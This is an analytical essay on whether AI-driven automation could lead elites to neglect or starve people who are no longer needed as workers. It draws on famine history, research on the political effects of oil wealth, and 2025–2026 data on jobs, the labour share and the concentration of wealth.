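Nazi Germany set out to starve people, whereas most historians do not think the rulers of Bengal, Ireland or China did. In the months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, its officials planned to seize grain there at the cost of tens of millions of lives. Kay (2013) attributes the idea to Herbert Backe, the second-ranking official in the food ministry. According to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, the planners classed the food that normally went to Soviet cities and less fertile regions as "surplus", and later estimated that 30 million people would starve.

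Much of the debate concerns a meeting of senior officials on 2 May 1941, whose minutes record that tens of millions would starve. *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* objects that historians have built sweeping theories on single documents like this one. But other documents support the same reading. Economic guidelines of 23 May 1941 state that many tens of millions of people would become "superfluous" and would have to die or move to Siberia. In *Chartbook 453 22 June 1941*, the historian Tooze (2026) describes a related plan to settle Germans in eastern Europe and remove at least 31 million people. He writes that the planners were interested only in people who could work.

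Germany carried out only part of the Hunger Plan. In the interview *The Nazi killing mentality*, Tooze explains that Germany had too few troops behind the front to starve 30 to 40 million people. Some soldiers also felt sorry for starving families and gave them food. The army could more easily starve people it had imprisoned or surrounded. About three million captured Soviet soldiers died, around two million of them by February 1942, and hundreds of thousands of civilians died in besieged Leningrad. In November 1941 the army's quartermaster-general, Eduard Wagner, told other officers that prisoners who did not work were to starve. By then Germany had decided it needed Soviet prisoners as labourers, but many were already too weak to work.

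The Nazi Hunger Plan is the closest precedent for Carvalho's fear that an elite might exterminate people it had no use for. A shortage of soldiers and the sympathy some soldiers felt limited the killing, and neither would limit it if robots did the guarding. But the planners wanted their victims' food because Germany was short of it, a motive that an elite with plenty of food would lack. Such an elite would need some other reason to let people starve, such as hatred or a wish for their land, both of which the Nazis also had.

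### The long trend

Alex de Waal, who studies famine at Tufts University, leads work on a catalogue of every famine since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. The catalogue also classifies each famine by its causes and by the role of political intent, according to *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (de Waal, Hatton and Krifcher, 2025). These famines killed about 140 million people, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*. Around 130 million died before 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022, although the world's population more than doubled in the later period.

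Famines have mainly become less deadly. They have become only slightly less frequent, with new famines falling from about five a decade to about four after 1950. There are signs that the decline in deaths is reversing, since famines killed as many people in the most recent five years as in all of 1990–2000.

In *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines*, de Waal attributes 36 of 68 famines mainly to armed conflict, 16 to bad weather or other natural events, 11 to government policy and 5 to genocide. All 16 natural ones struck countries with yearly output below $1,100 per person in 2011 dollars, and the last of them began in the 1980s. Nearly every country is now richer than that. Growth therefore seems to protect people well against bad harvests, but less well against war. The Second World War caused a cluster of famines, some in fairly rich countries. The World Peace Foundation's *War Famines*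 estimates that about one ongoing war in ten leads, directly or indirectly, to a famine on this scale.

This record is evidence against a simple prediction that inequality leads to mass starvation, because famine deaths fell while inequality was high in many countries. It is less useful for judging neglect through markets. None of the four causes is a collapse in pay, so a famine like Bengal's has to be listed under another cause. The catalogue may also leave out hunger that shortens many lives slowly, without a crisis.

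### Do democracies prevent famine?

Sen argues that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy, because a free press warns the government and voters can punish it for failing to act. He accepts that democracies can still have chronic hunger.

The African record is consistent with his claim. The World Peace Foundation's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* counts 22 famines. Of these, 13 happened in countries without meaningful elections and 8 in countries with elections that were not free. One happened in an electoral democracy, Nigeria, in 2016 during the Boko Haram insurgency. None happened in a liberal democracy, which has strong courts and protected rights as well as free elections.

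The absence of famines in Africa's liberal democracies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the continent has had few such democracies. If they made up, say, 5% of country-years since independence and were as likely as other countries to have a famine, there would still be about a one in three chance that none of the 22 famines happened in one. Also, 17 of the 22 happened during conflicts, and countries at war are less likely to be democratic, so peace may explain part of the difference.

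Statistical studies that compare more countries disagree. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer studied famine deaths in poorer countries from 1972 to 2000 and found that democracies could have such deaths but tended to have fewer. Foreign food aid seemed to matter even more than the type of government, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource. Moderate aid was enough to prevent large numbers of deaths in democracies, while autocracies needed much more. Olivier Rubin, who also compared countries, found little support for Sen's claim.

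Critics cite Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 as exceptions. De Waal replies in the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* that famines in countries with relatively free expression have mostly been small, usually killing fewer than 100,000 people. He adds that Malawi's government had almost no freedom to act, and that the victims in India and Niger were minorities with little political influence. Plümper and Neumayer likewise argue that a government may lose few votes by ignoring a famine that affects a small group.

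The claim that functioning democracies don't have famines is true by definition if "functioning" means "able to prevent famine". The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that democracies very rarely let large numbers of their own voters starve to death. This doesn't cover people who are ruled by a democracy but can't vote in it. Ireland sent members to the British Parliament, but many were landowners and hardly any poor people could vote. Bengal had elected ministers, but they had no say over British ships. The people whose money or ships could have ended these famines answered to voters elsewhere, much as the owners of AI might.

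### Proposals to let countries starve

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the American brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a former diplomat, predicted that the world would soon run short of food. They proposed that the United States triage hungry countries into three groups. Some, such as Libya, would manage without help. Others, such as Pakistan, should receive food because it could save them. They considered India, Egypt and Haiti beyond saving and proposed sending them none.

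Ehrlich (1968) was just as sure that famine was coming, predicting in *The population bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and 1980s whatever anyone did. Poor harvests then made triage seem more urgent. In the mid-1970s, *Time* reported that the world's food reserves had fallen to 27 days' supply, and NZPA-Reuter's *‘Leave poorest to starve’ argued* described American academics who wanted rich countries to stop feeding the poorest ones.

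The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known argument against helping poor countries in *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974). He compared a rich country to a lifeboat with 50 people aboard, room for 10 more, and 100 swimmers begging to get in. Taking all of them would sink the boat, and taking 10 would use up its safety margin and require choosing which 10. He also argued that food aid makes later famines worse, because it lets populations grow beyond what their land can support.

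The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance ought to do so. In *Practical Ethics* (1979) he accepted that giving aid would be wrong if it caused more suffering later. But letting people starve causes certain deaths now to avoid uncertain ones later. For example, if refusing aid lets a million people die now but might save three million later, it saves lives on average only if the forecast has more than a one in three chance of being right. Donors could also pay for contraception and better farming, which reduce the later danger without letting anyone die.

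In *Lifeboat Earth* (1975), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that if a lifeboat has enough food for everyone aboard, people who withhold it from a passenger until she dies have killed her. Owning the food does not by itself justify this. Her argument applies to a rich AI economy better than Hardin's, because his depends on scarcity. It would give other people a reason to treat withholding food as a crime and not just a lack of charity, though it wouldn't make a selfish owner share.

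The United States never adopted the Paddocks' list, but it did use food to pressure other governments. Religion Online's *The Ethics of Triage* quotes Earl Butz, the agriculture secretary, as calling food "a weapon". In 1974 the United States held up food shipments to Bangladesh because Bangladesh had sold jute sacks to Cuba. Floods and a jump in rice prices caused a famine there the same year, and estimates of the death toll range from 26,000 to 1.5 million.

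The forecast was badly wrong about India. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, as farmers planted new high-yielding varieties. Indian women had nearly six children on average in the late 1960s and now have about two. The most recent Indian famine in de Waal's data was in 1973. Egypt has avoided famine, partly by importing wheat and subsidising bread. Of the three countries, only Haiti still resembles the Paddocks' description, and the World Peace Foundation's *History & Future of Famine* lists it among today's food emergencies. Ehrlich predicted hundreds of millions of deaths. Major famines killed fewer than 9 million people in half a century, though chronic hunger killed many more.

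India's recovery shows how risky triage between countries is. Two well-informed men judged that half a billion Indians were beyond saving, and within a few years they turned out to be wrong. If Washington had followed their advice, the resulting deaths would have seemed to confirm their judgment. India did receive a great deal of American grain in the 1960s, so its recovery doesn't prove that it would have managed alone.

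### What carries over to an automated economy

Many famine victims starved even though somebody needed their work, whereas writers who fear an intelligence curse expect people to lose protection once nobody needs it. Irish landlords lost up to a third of their rents during the famine, and farmers had to pay more for labour. China's planners meant to leave peasants enough food to stay productive.

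There seem to be two main reasons why the need for their labour did not save them. An easily replaced worker had little protection, even if the economy needed workers like her. And the employers who needed workers often didn't control the food or money. An Irish farmer who wanted his labourers to survive could not make the Treasury reopen the soup kitchens. Replacing workers with machines would therefore take away a protection that was already weak for the poorest people.

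When those in charge had to choose whom to feed, people's usefulness mattered. Calcutta's war workers got cheap rice while farm labourers starved, and Chinese cities received grain from villages where people were dying of hunger. If food became scarce in an automated economy, working would no longer improve most people's chances of getting it.

Scarcity is also the biggest difference between these cases and a rich AI economy. The Bengal famine and the Hunger Plan both took place during a world war, and China was very poor. Ireland is the closest parallel. It belonged to one of the richest states of its time, which was at peace at home, could afford more relief and had shown that it could feed three million people a day. Its famine makes it hard to rule out neglect just because feeding people would be cheap.

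The aftermath would probably be worse than in Ireland. Irish labourers who survived could bargain for higher pay because there were fewer of them. Barnett does not expect such a recovery once machines can fill every vacancy.

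## What oil-rich states show about governments that do not need workers

In Bengal, Ireland and China, the people in power still lived off other people's work. The rulers of some oil states hardly depend on that work, so these states are the closest existing test of the intelligence curse. Saudi Aramco pumps nearly all of Saudi Arabia's oil with about 75,000 employees, in a country of about 35 million people, and oil brings in more than half of the government's revenue.

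The intelligence curse hypothesis predicts that rulers with such an income will build fewer schools and clinics than rulers who live on taxes, that more children will die, and that citizens will have fewer political rights. The older rentier state theory also predicts fewer rights, but it holds that rulers will keep the public quiet with generous welfare, so the two theories differ on schooling and child deaths. Child deaths are the most closely tied to hunger of these measures, because undernutrition contributes to nearly half of deaths before the age of five.

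### Political rights

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, spend freely and pay for large security forces.

But Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in much besides oil, so comparing countries can mislead. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) instead followed 163 countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. Of the 53 that relied on oil or minerals, only eight tended to become less democratic as their resource income rose. In 19, democracy and resource income tended to rise together, and in 26 there was no clear pattern. The study's statistical tests also did not find that resource income made countries less democratic.

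Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used Haber and Menaldo's data and reached a different conclusion. They first objected that Haber and Menaldo had tracked the oil states without a control group. If oil states' average democracy score rose from 20 to 30 out of 100 while other states' rose from 30 to 60, someone who looked only at the oil states would see progress, although oil may have reduced their gain by 20 points.

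They also objected to the dates, because no country produced much oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. They cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic about as often as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500.

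This is good evidence that oil money helps autocrats once they control it, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the break is set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set at 1984. In 2017 Lall corrected the data for missing values and also found a curse only after the nationalisations. But *Does oil really curse democracy?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, 2018) found no robust long-run effect in 127 countries between 1974 and 2012. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) concludes that researchers still disagree about whether a general curse exists, though there is substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule.

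Countries that run low on oil provide a test in the opposite direction. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries before and after their oil output per person peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of about 9 points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell and protests for democracy increased, as the theory predicts. Something else might have caused these changes, but it would have had to coincide with peaks spread over several decades.

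### Child deaths

An autocracy can feed its people, so the loss of political rights does not by itself show neglect. In *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011*, Wigley (2017) found that, across 167 countries, those with little petroleum reduced child deaths more than petroleum-rich ones did. By contrast, in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Smith (2013) found that after a major discovery in countries that had not been rich in resources, incomes and education levels rose and fewer infants died, while democratic institutions weakened.

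Researchers disagree partly because they use different comparisons. In a hypothetical poor country, 90 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five. The country finds oil, its average income rises fivefold, and child deaths fall to 60 per 1,000. In a country that reached the same income through manufacturing, only 20 die. The oil state has done badly for its income but well compared with its own past. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, point out that most studies finding harm adjust for national income, which makes oil states look worse.

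The comparisons are relevant to different claims about AI. The intelligence curse is mainly the claim that rulers will waste an opportunity, and the comparison with the manufacturing country supports it. For people to be left without food, they would have to end up worse off than before, and Smith's results are evidence against oil having that effect. The results can't rule it out for AI, because AI might make everyone else's work worthless, which finding oil doesn't normally do.

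### Equatorial Guinea and Oman

Oil states also differ enormously from one another, which averages don't show. Equatorial Guinea and Oman each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. In Oman, deaths per 1,000 young children fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, which was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

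Eibl and Hertog call the Equatorial Guinean figures infant mortality, but the figures probably cover all children under five. *Determinants of under-five mortality in Africa*, a 2026 study of 45 countries, gives almost the same number, 112, for that age group. It also finds that Equatorial Guinea had the highest average income of the 45 and spent the smallest share of it on health. Equatorial Guinea is the best real example of what the intelligence curse predicts, because the country had the money and the president's circle kept it.

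Oman looked similar at first. Oil revenue began arriving in the 1960s, but Sultan Said's 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." By then Marxist rebels in the south aimed to take over the whole country. In July 1970 his son Qaboos deposed him with British help. Qaboos and the British believed that development would prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and the army grew too, because oil could pay for both.

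Eibl and Hertog tested whether this happened elsewhere by comparing countries that faced a serious opposition movement with a weighted mix of similar countries that didn't. In oil-rich states where the movement wanted to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in the weighted mix. Oil-poor states showed no such gain, nor did oil-rich states whose rebels wanted to break away. The main estimate rests on only nine countries, and the effect was clear only for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution.

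These results support the idea that fear makes elites share. Rulers may also plan further ahead in some states than in others. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* reports that oil harms children most under autocrats who expect to lose power soon, because they spend the oil money on their supporters.

### Norway

Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it struck oil in 1969, and its national insurance scheme began in 1967. The state put much of its oil income into a fund that now holds more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Governments aim to spend no more than about 3 per cent of the fund a year. Only about 2 in 1,000 Norwegian children die before age five.

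Other countries' experience suggests that this was not just luck. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 oil countries with weighted mixes of similar countries without oil. Discoveries harmed democracy in most of the 12, but not in those that were already highly democratic. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) found a similar pattern within Brazil, where a fixed formula gives towns money from offshore oil according to their population and the shape of the coast. Local politicians can't influence the formula, so the money arrives almost at random. In about 950 municipalities, the money helped sitting politicians win re-election mainly where the institutions meant to check them were weak. They hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns.

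However, Norway is a weaker test of the intelligence curse than it appears, because most Norwegian adults work and pay tax, so the state still gains by educating them and keeping them healthy. Norway shows that a strong democracy can share a windfall, but not what such a democracy would do if its citizens' work had no value.

### Insiders and outsiders in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies are closer to that situation. Their citizens have received free schooling and health care, subsidised power and well-paid government jobs, many of which the state does not need. *Child Mortality Transition in the Arabian Gulf* links the region's rapid fall in child deaths partly to growing health budgets. Yet foreigners do most private-sector work. They make up about half of the six monarchies' population, and roughly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

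In January 2011, days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president, Kuwait's ruler announced that every citizen would get 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free basic foods for 14 months. About 1.1 million citizens qualified. The country's 2.4 million foreigners, who included most of its builders, cleaners and cooks, got neither. In May 2020, when the pandemic had closed many businesses in Qatar, the Guardian reported that migrant workers there were begging for food. Qatar was one of the richest countries in the world, but these workers had lost their wages and had little claim on its welfare state.

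How much a Gulf state provides for people therefore depends little on how useful they are as workers. It looks after citizens whose work it hardly needs and gives much less to the foreigners who keep its economy running. This contradicts the simplest version of the intelligence curse, but it suggests a different danger, that an elite could treat its own nation or supporters very well while leaving everyone else to rely on the market.

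Rulers can also change who counts as a citizen, so people whose income depends on citizenship can lose that status by decree. Since 2024, Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people. The government says that many had obtained it by fraud or held a second nationality, and it has let some of them keep certain benefits.

Migrants do gain something from being needed. They usually earn more in the Gulf than at home, and they send home more than $100 billion a year, much of which feeds families in South Asia, Egypt and the Philippines. If robots took over building and cleaning, Gulf citizens' incomes might hardly change, but a migrant's family in Nepal could lose most of its food budget.

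Even generous states give far less to outsiders than to their own citizens. Norway, one of the world's most generous donors, spends about 1 per cent of its national income on foreign aid, and only some of that goes on food. If an elite received half the output of an economy ten times today's size and gave at that rate, it could pay for a healthy diet for everyone who can't afford one now. But few countries give that large a share today.

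### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays residents directly. The state began putting part of its oil revenue into an investment fund in the 1970s and has paid a yearly dividend since 1982. Nearly everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year can apply, including children, whether or not they work. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. A healthy diet costs about $1,100 a year on average in North America, so the 2025 payment would cover roughly nine tenths of it, and less in much of Alaska, where food costs more.

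Alaska's dividend is unusually open to newcomers compared with Kuwait's food scheme, since someone who moves there from Ohio can soon qualify. But the state can cut the payment. In 2016 the governor reduced it by roughly half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Alaskans could vote, had jobs and had received the money for more than 30 years, yet they could not fully protect it. A cut of that size would do much more harm to people who had no other income.

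### Where AI differs from oil

Oil gives a government income without workers, but people's labour is still worth something. A farmer in Equatorial Guinea whom the state ignores can still sell cassava or look for work abroad. If automation lowered wages everywhere, neglected people would lose both options, so the same neglect would probably do more harm than it does in oil states. Rulers of oil states also still depend on soldiers, as the sultan of Oman did.

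Ownership also differs. Private companies currently take most of the profits from AI, much as foreign companies took most oil profits before the 1970s. Andersen and Ross find no strong evidence of a curse in that period. If AI followed the same pattern, the danger to democracy would grow when a government gained direct control of AI income. But the old oil companies mostly answered to owners abroad and earned little compared with the whole economy. A company that earned a large part of its own country's income might influence the government even if it stayed private.

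The country where the income arrives matters too. Many oil states were poor and had weak institutions when production began, whereas much of the AI industry is in the United States, which has long had elections and courts. The evidence from Norway and the 12-country study suggests that Americans would have better odds than the people of Equatorial Guinea did. A garment worker in Bangladesh would be closer to the position of a migrant in Qatar, except that the owners of the machines would not need her work.

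## Measurements of AI's effect on inequality so far

Most people, including the migrant in Qatar and the garment worker in Bangladesh, can still sell their work. Data from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of whether machines are starting to take that work and whether AI's owners are getting the income. The best data come from the United States, which also has most of the largest AI companies. They clearly show that income and wealth have shifted towards owners, but the evidence that AI caused the shift is much weaker.

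### Missing office jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if the number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. This gap is the main finding of *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers found that the gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than dismissing workers. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

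The estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs assumes that the trend before 2019 would have continued. If annual growth in these jobs would have slowed by about two thirds of a percentage point anyway, for example because the population is ageing, no jobs would be missing. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

Their figures on entry-level jobs are more direct evidence of AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021. In the broader economy, it hardly changed. Interest rates affect every industry, so they can't easily explain the difference, unless the industries that use AI most are also the ones that hired too many people in 2021.

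The best-known study that finds an effect is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. In the paper's first version, the fall was 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

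Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which rules out some other causes. If a bank hires 10 per cent fewer people of every kind because borrowing has become expensive, the comparison cancels that out. But if the bank responds by cancelling software projects in particular, it will hire fewer junior programmers, and the researchers will wrongly attribute that drop to AI.

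Some evidence suggests that causes other than AI contributed to the decline among beginners. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, points out that the US central bank began raising interest rates eight months before ChatGPT's release. Two studies found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall between those two events. Remote work may also have made beginners less attractive to employers, because they learn more slowly when they rarely meet their colleagues. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues added controls for such causes and found that the decline among beginners became noticeable only in 2024. By then AI was much better and more firms were using it, which makes it a more plausible cause of the remaining decline.

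Other measures show no effect. SIEPR divides workers into five groups by how exposed their occupations are to AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 in the least exposed. Over the past year, job postings for software developers have grown faster than postings for other occupations. Only 5 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that AI had changed the number of people they employed, and as many of those firms had added workers as had cut them.

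Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2025) is the most careful study to find no effect of AI on jobs or pay. They asked 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of it, and linked the answers to official records of jobs and pay. AI had changed what people did at work, but not their employment, hours or earnings, and the first version of the study ruled out effects on pay larger than about 1 per cent. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used AI to answer questions and draft text. The study is therefore strong evidence that chatbots had not lowered pay in Denmark by then, but weak evidence about the effects of agents that can finish a day's programming alone.

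The American findings conflict less than they seem to. Statisticians generally assign unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in. A graduate who has never had a programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, and if she works in a café she doesn't count as unemployed. Firms could therefore stop hiring beginners without raising measured unemployment in occupations exposed to AI. Much like the Stanford reviewers, I think the evidence points to a small effect on total employment and probably a real one on young people entering office work.

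Figures from companies that sell AI services or advice look much better for workers. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that headcount grew by 52 per cent at the American companies most exposed to AI and by 36 per cent at the least exposed, and that wages also grew faster at the most exposed companies. Ramp, which manages business spending, found that firms' employment grew by 10 per cent in the two years after they adopted AI. Neither figure shows that AI created the jobs, because firms that are doing well can afford both more software and more staff.

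AI seems to have first affected people who are not close to hunger. About 63 per cent of American graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, managerial, business or financial occupations, compared with 17 per cent of people the same age without a degree, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026). Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Most of them can take another job or ask their parents for help. Poorer people could still lose work if graduates take jobs that would otherwise have gone to them.

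AI has also narrowed some differences in performance among people who have jobs. In a large call centre, an AI assistant helped novices and less skilled agents resolve 30 per cent more problems an hour but did not make the most skilled agents faster. In a trial among Kenyan business owners, however, weaker performers did worse with AI. An employer who can get nearly expert work from a novice may pay novices more or stop paying extra for experts. Either way, pay would become more equal among workers, but the owner might keep most of the gain.

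### A falling labour share

American workers' share of income is at its lowest since the official series, which covers businesses outside farming, began in 1947. The latest figure in the table comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figures for the 1980s, the 1990s, the years since 2020 and early 2025 come from Scheid's *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (2026), and the one for 2000 comes from Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

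| Period | Labour share |
|---|---|
| 1980s, average | 62.4% |
| 1990s, average | 61.7% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Since the start of 2020, average | 55.5% |
| Early 2025 | 55.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, was 49.6 per cent in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of that income.

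About three quarters of the fall in the share since 2000 happened before 2025, when AI was doing little of the economy's work. The rest happened in about a year and a half, several times faster than before. But the share also fell quickly at times in the 2000s, without AI, and the government often revises its recent figures.

Part of the fall in labor's share of income comes from how income is classified. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein cites work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on doctors, lawyers and other people who own the firms they work in. Changes in tax law made it cheaper for them to take their income as profit instead of salary. A surgeon might do the same operations for the same money, but statisticians would now count some of her pay as income from capital. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to this shift. If the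 same proportion applies to the official series, the shift accounts for nearly 4 of the 11 percentage points lost since 2000.

For the rest, Bernstein gives a simple rule, which is approximately

$$\frac{\Delta s}{s} \approx g_w - \pi - g_y$$

where $s$ is the labour share, $g_w$ the growth of hourly pay, $\pi$ inflation and $g_y$ the growth of output per hour. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 4.2 per cent, prices by about 3.5 per cent and output per hour by 2.4 per cent. The rule gives a fall of 1.7 per cent, or about 0.9 percentage points. Workers could still buy 0.7 per cent more with an hour's pay than a year earlier. Their share shrank because output grew faster than their pay did, so the average worker had fallen behind without becoming poorer.

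AI could have caused this by raising output per hour or by weakening workers' bargaining power. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, doubts that AI has raised output per hour much. He attributes the productivity gains mostly to older kinds of automation, cost-cutting and investment that came before the AI boom (Roytburg, 2026, *'I don't think there's a floor'*). Other economists Scheid interviewed think AI has already helped firms put off hiring.

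A country's labour share can fall because industries pay workers a smaller share of their income, or because business moves from industries that pay workers a large share, such as health care, to industries that pay them a smaller one. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that nearly all of the fall between 2019 and 2024 happened within industries, as it had after the two previous recessions. One of its authors told Scheid that the share seemed to be falling in all industries. AI use is concentrated in technology and finance, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause of such a widespread fall. However, the analysis by industry stops in 2024, before the latest drop.

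The rise in profits has been similarly broad. Dean Baker's *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026) compares industries' profits in 2019 with those in the second quarter of 2026. Makers of computers and electronics earned about four times as much, as one would expect in an AI boom. But drug and other chemical companies did nearly as well, and fossil fuel companies earned almost seven times as much. War in the Middle East raised oil prices in 2026, which increased energy profits and reduced what everyone's pay could buy, so some of the latest fall in the labour share is probably due to oil. Food processors' profits grew slightly more slowly than the economy, so these figures show no sign that they were taking a growing share of it.

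*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, from the think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that America needs companies to keep more of their earnings so that they can invest. It reports that after-tax profits rose by 113 per cent between early 2015 and early 2026, while total wages and salaries rose by 68 per cent. Investment could raise future pay, as it has in the past, but the new machines a company buys with its profits still belong to its shareholders.

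### Who has gained from AI shares

By mid-2026 the richest 1 per cent of American households held 32.5 per cent of household wealth, the largest share since the Federal Reserve's figures began in 1989, and the poorer half held 2.3 per cent (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The gains were largest at the very top. The richest 0.1 per cent had gained $14.5 trillion since the end of 2019, more than doubling their wealth to about $28 trillion (Ensign and Lahart, 2026, *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich*). The rest of the top 1 per cent gained 68 per cent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*).

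The poorer half's wealth grew by a larger percentage than any other group's over those years, because house prices rose and the government made large payments during the pandemic. Its total is still only about $4 trillion. If a household with $30,000 in savings and one with $100 million both double their money, the second gains $100 million and the first only $30,000, so the gap in dollars can grow greatly even while the poor's wealth is growing faster in percentage terms.

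Some comparisons of wealth gains sound more dramatic than they are because rich households started with so much more. The Center for American Progress' *Wealth Inequality Has Grown During the Trump Administration* calculates that since the end of 2024 the average US household in the top 0.1 per cent has gained more than 8,000 times as much as the average household in the poorer half. But it already had thousands of times as much wealth, and in mid-2026 the ratio was roughly 3,400 to one. The rich households' wealth therefore grew a bit more than twice as fast in percentage terms, which is a real change from the years before but much less extraordinary than the 8,000 figure suggests.

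About $10 trillion of the top 0.1 per cent's gain came from shares and mutual funds. Nobody publishes how much of this was due to AI, but it can be roughly estimated. Michael Cembalest of the bank JPMorgan calculated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced 75 per cent of the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT appeared. If four fifths of the $10 trillion came after ChatGPT appeared, and the same 75 per cent applies to it, AI-related companies account for $6 trillion, or about 40 per cent of everything the top 0.1 per cent gained.

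That figure probably overstates AI's own contribution, because Microsoft, Amazon and other companies in the group also earn a great deal from other businesses. Similarly, SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 made Elon Musk the world's first trillionaire, according to Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026), but the company builds rockets as well as AI. Still, AI has clearly added trillions of dollars to the largest fortunes, which is the best evidence so far that its gains go to a few people.

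NJFAC's *Falling wages, surging wealth* (2026) reports figures by the economists Gabriel Zucman and Emmanuel Saez for the richest 0.00001 per cent of Americans, now about 20 people. Their fortunes equal about 12 per cent of the country's annual output, compared with about 3 per cent for the same fraction of the population at the height of the Gilded Age, in the late nineteenth century.

However, share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, not money the companies have already taken from anyone. A company that earns $20 billion a year and sells for $1 trillion is priced at 50 times its annual profit. Buyers will pay that only if they think its profits will grow. Much of the new AI wealth therefore depends on the expectation that AI will bring its owners a large income, which could be wrong.

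Shares in AI companies fell in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 5.5 per cent, leaving it about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). It was slightly lower on 4 December. An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Federal Reserve's wealth figures end in June, so they include neither these falls nor the gains just before them.

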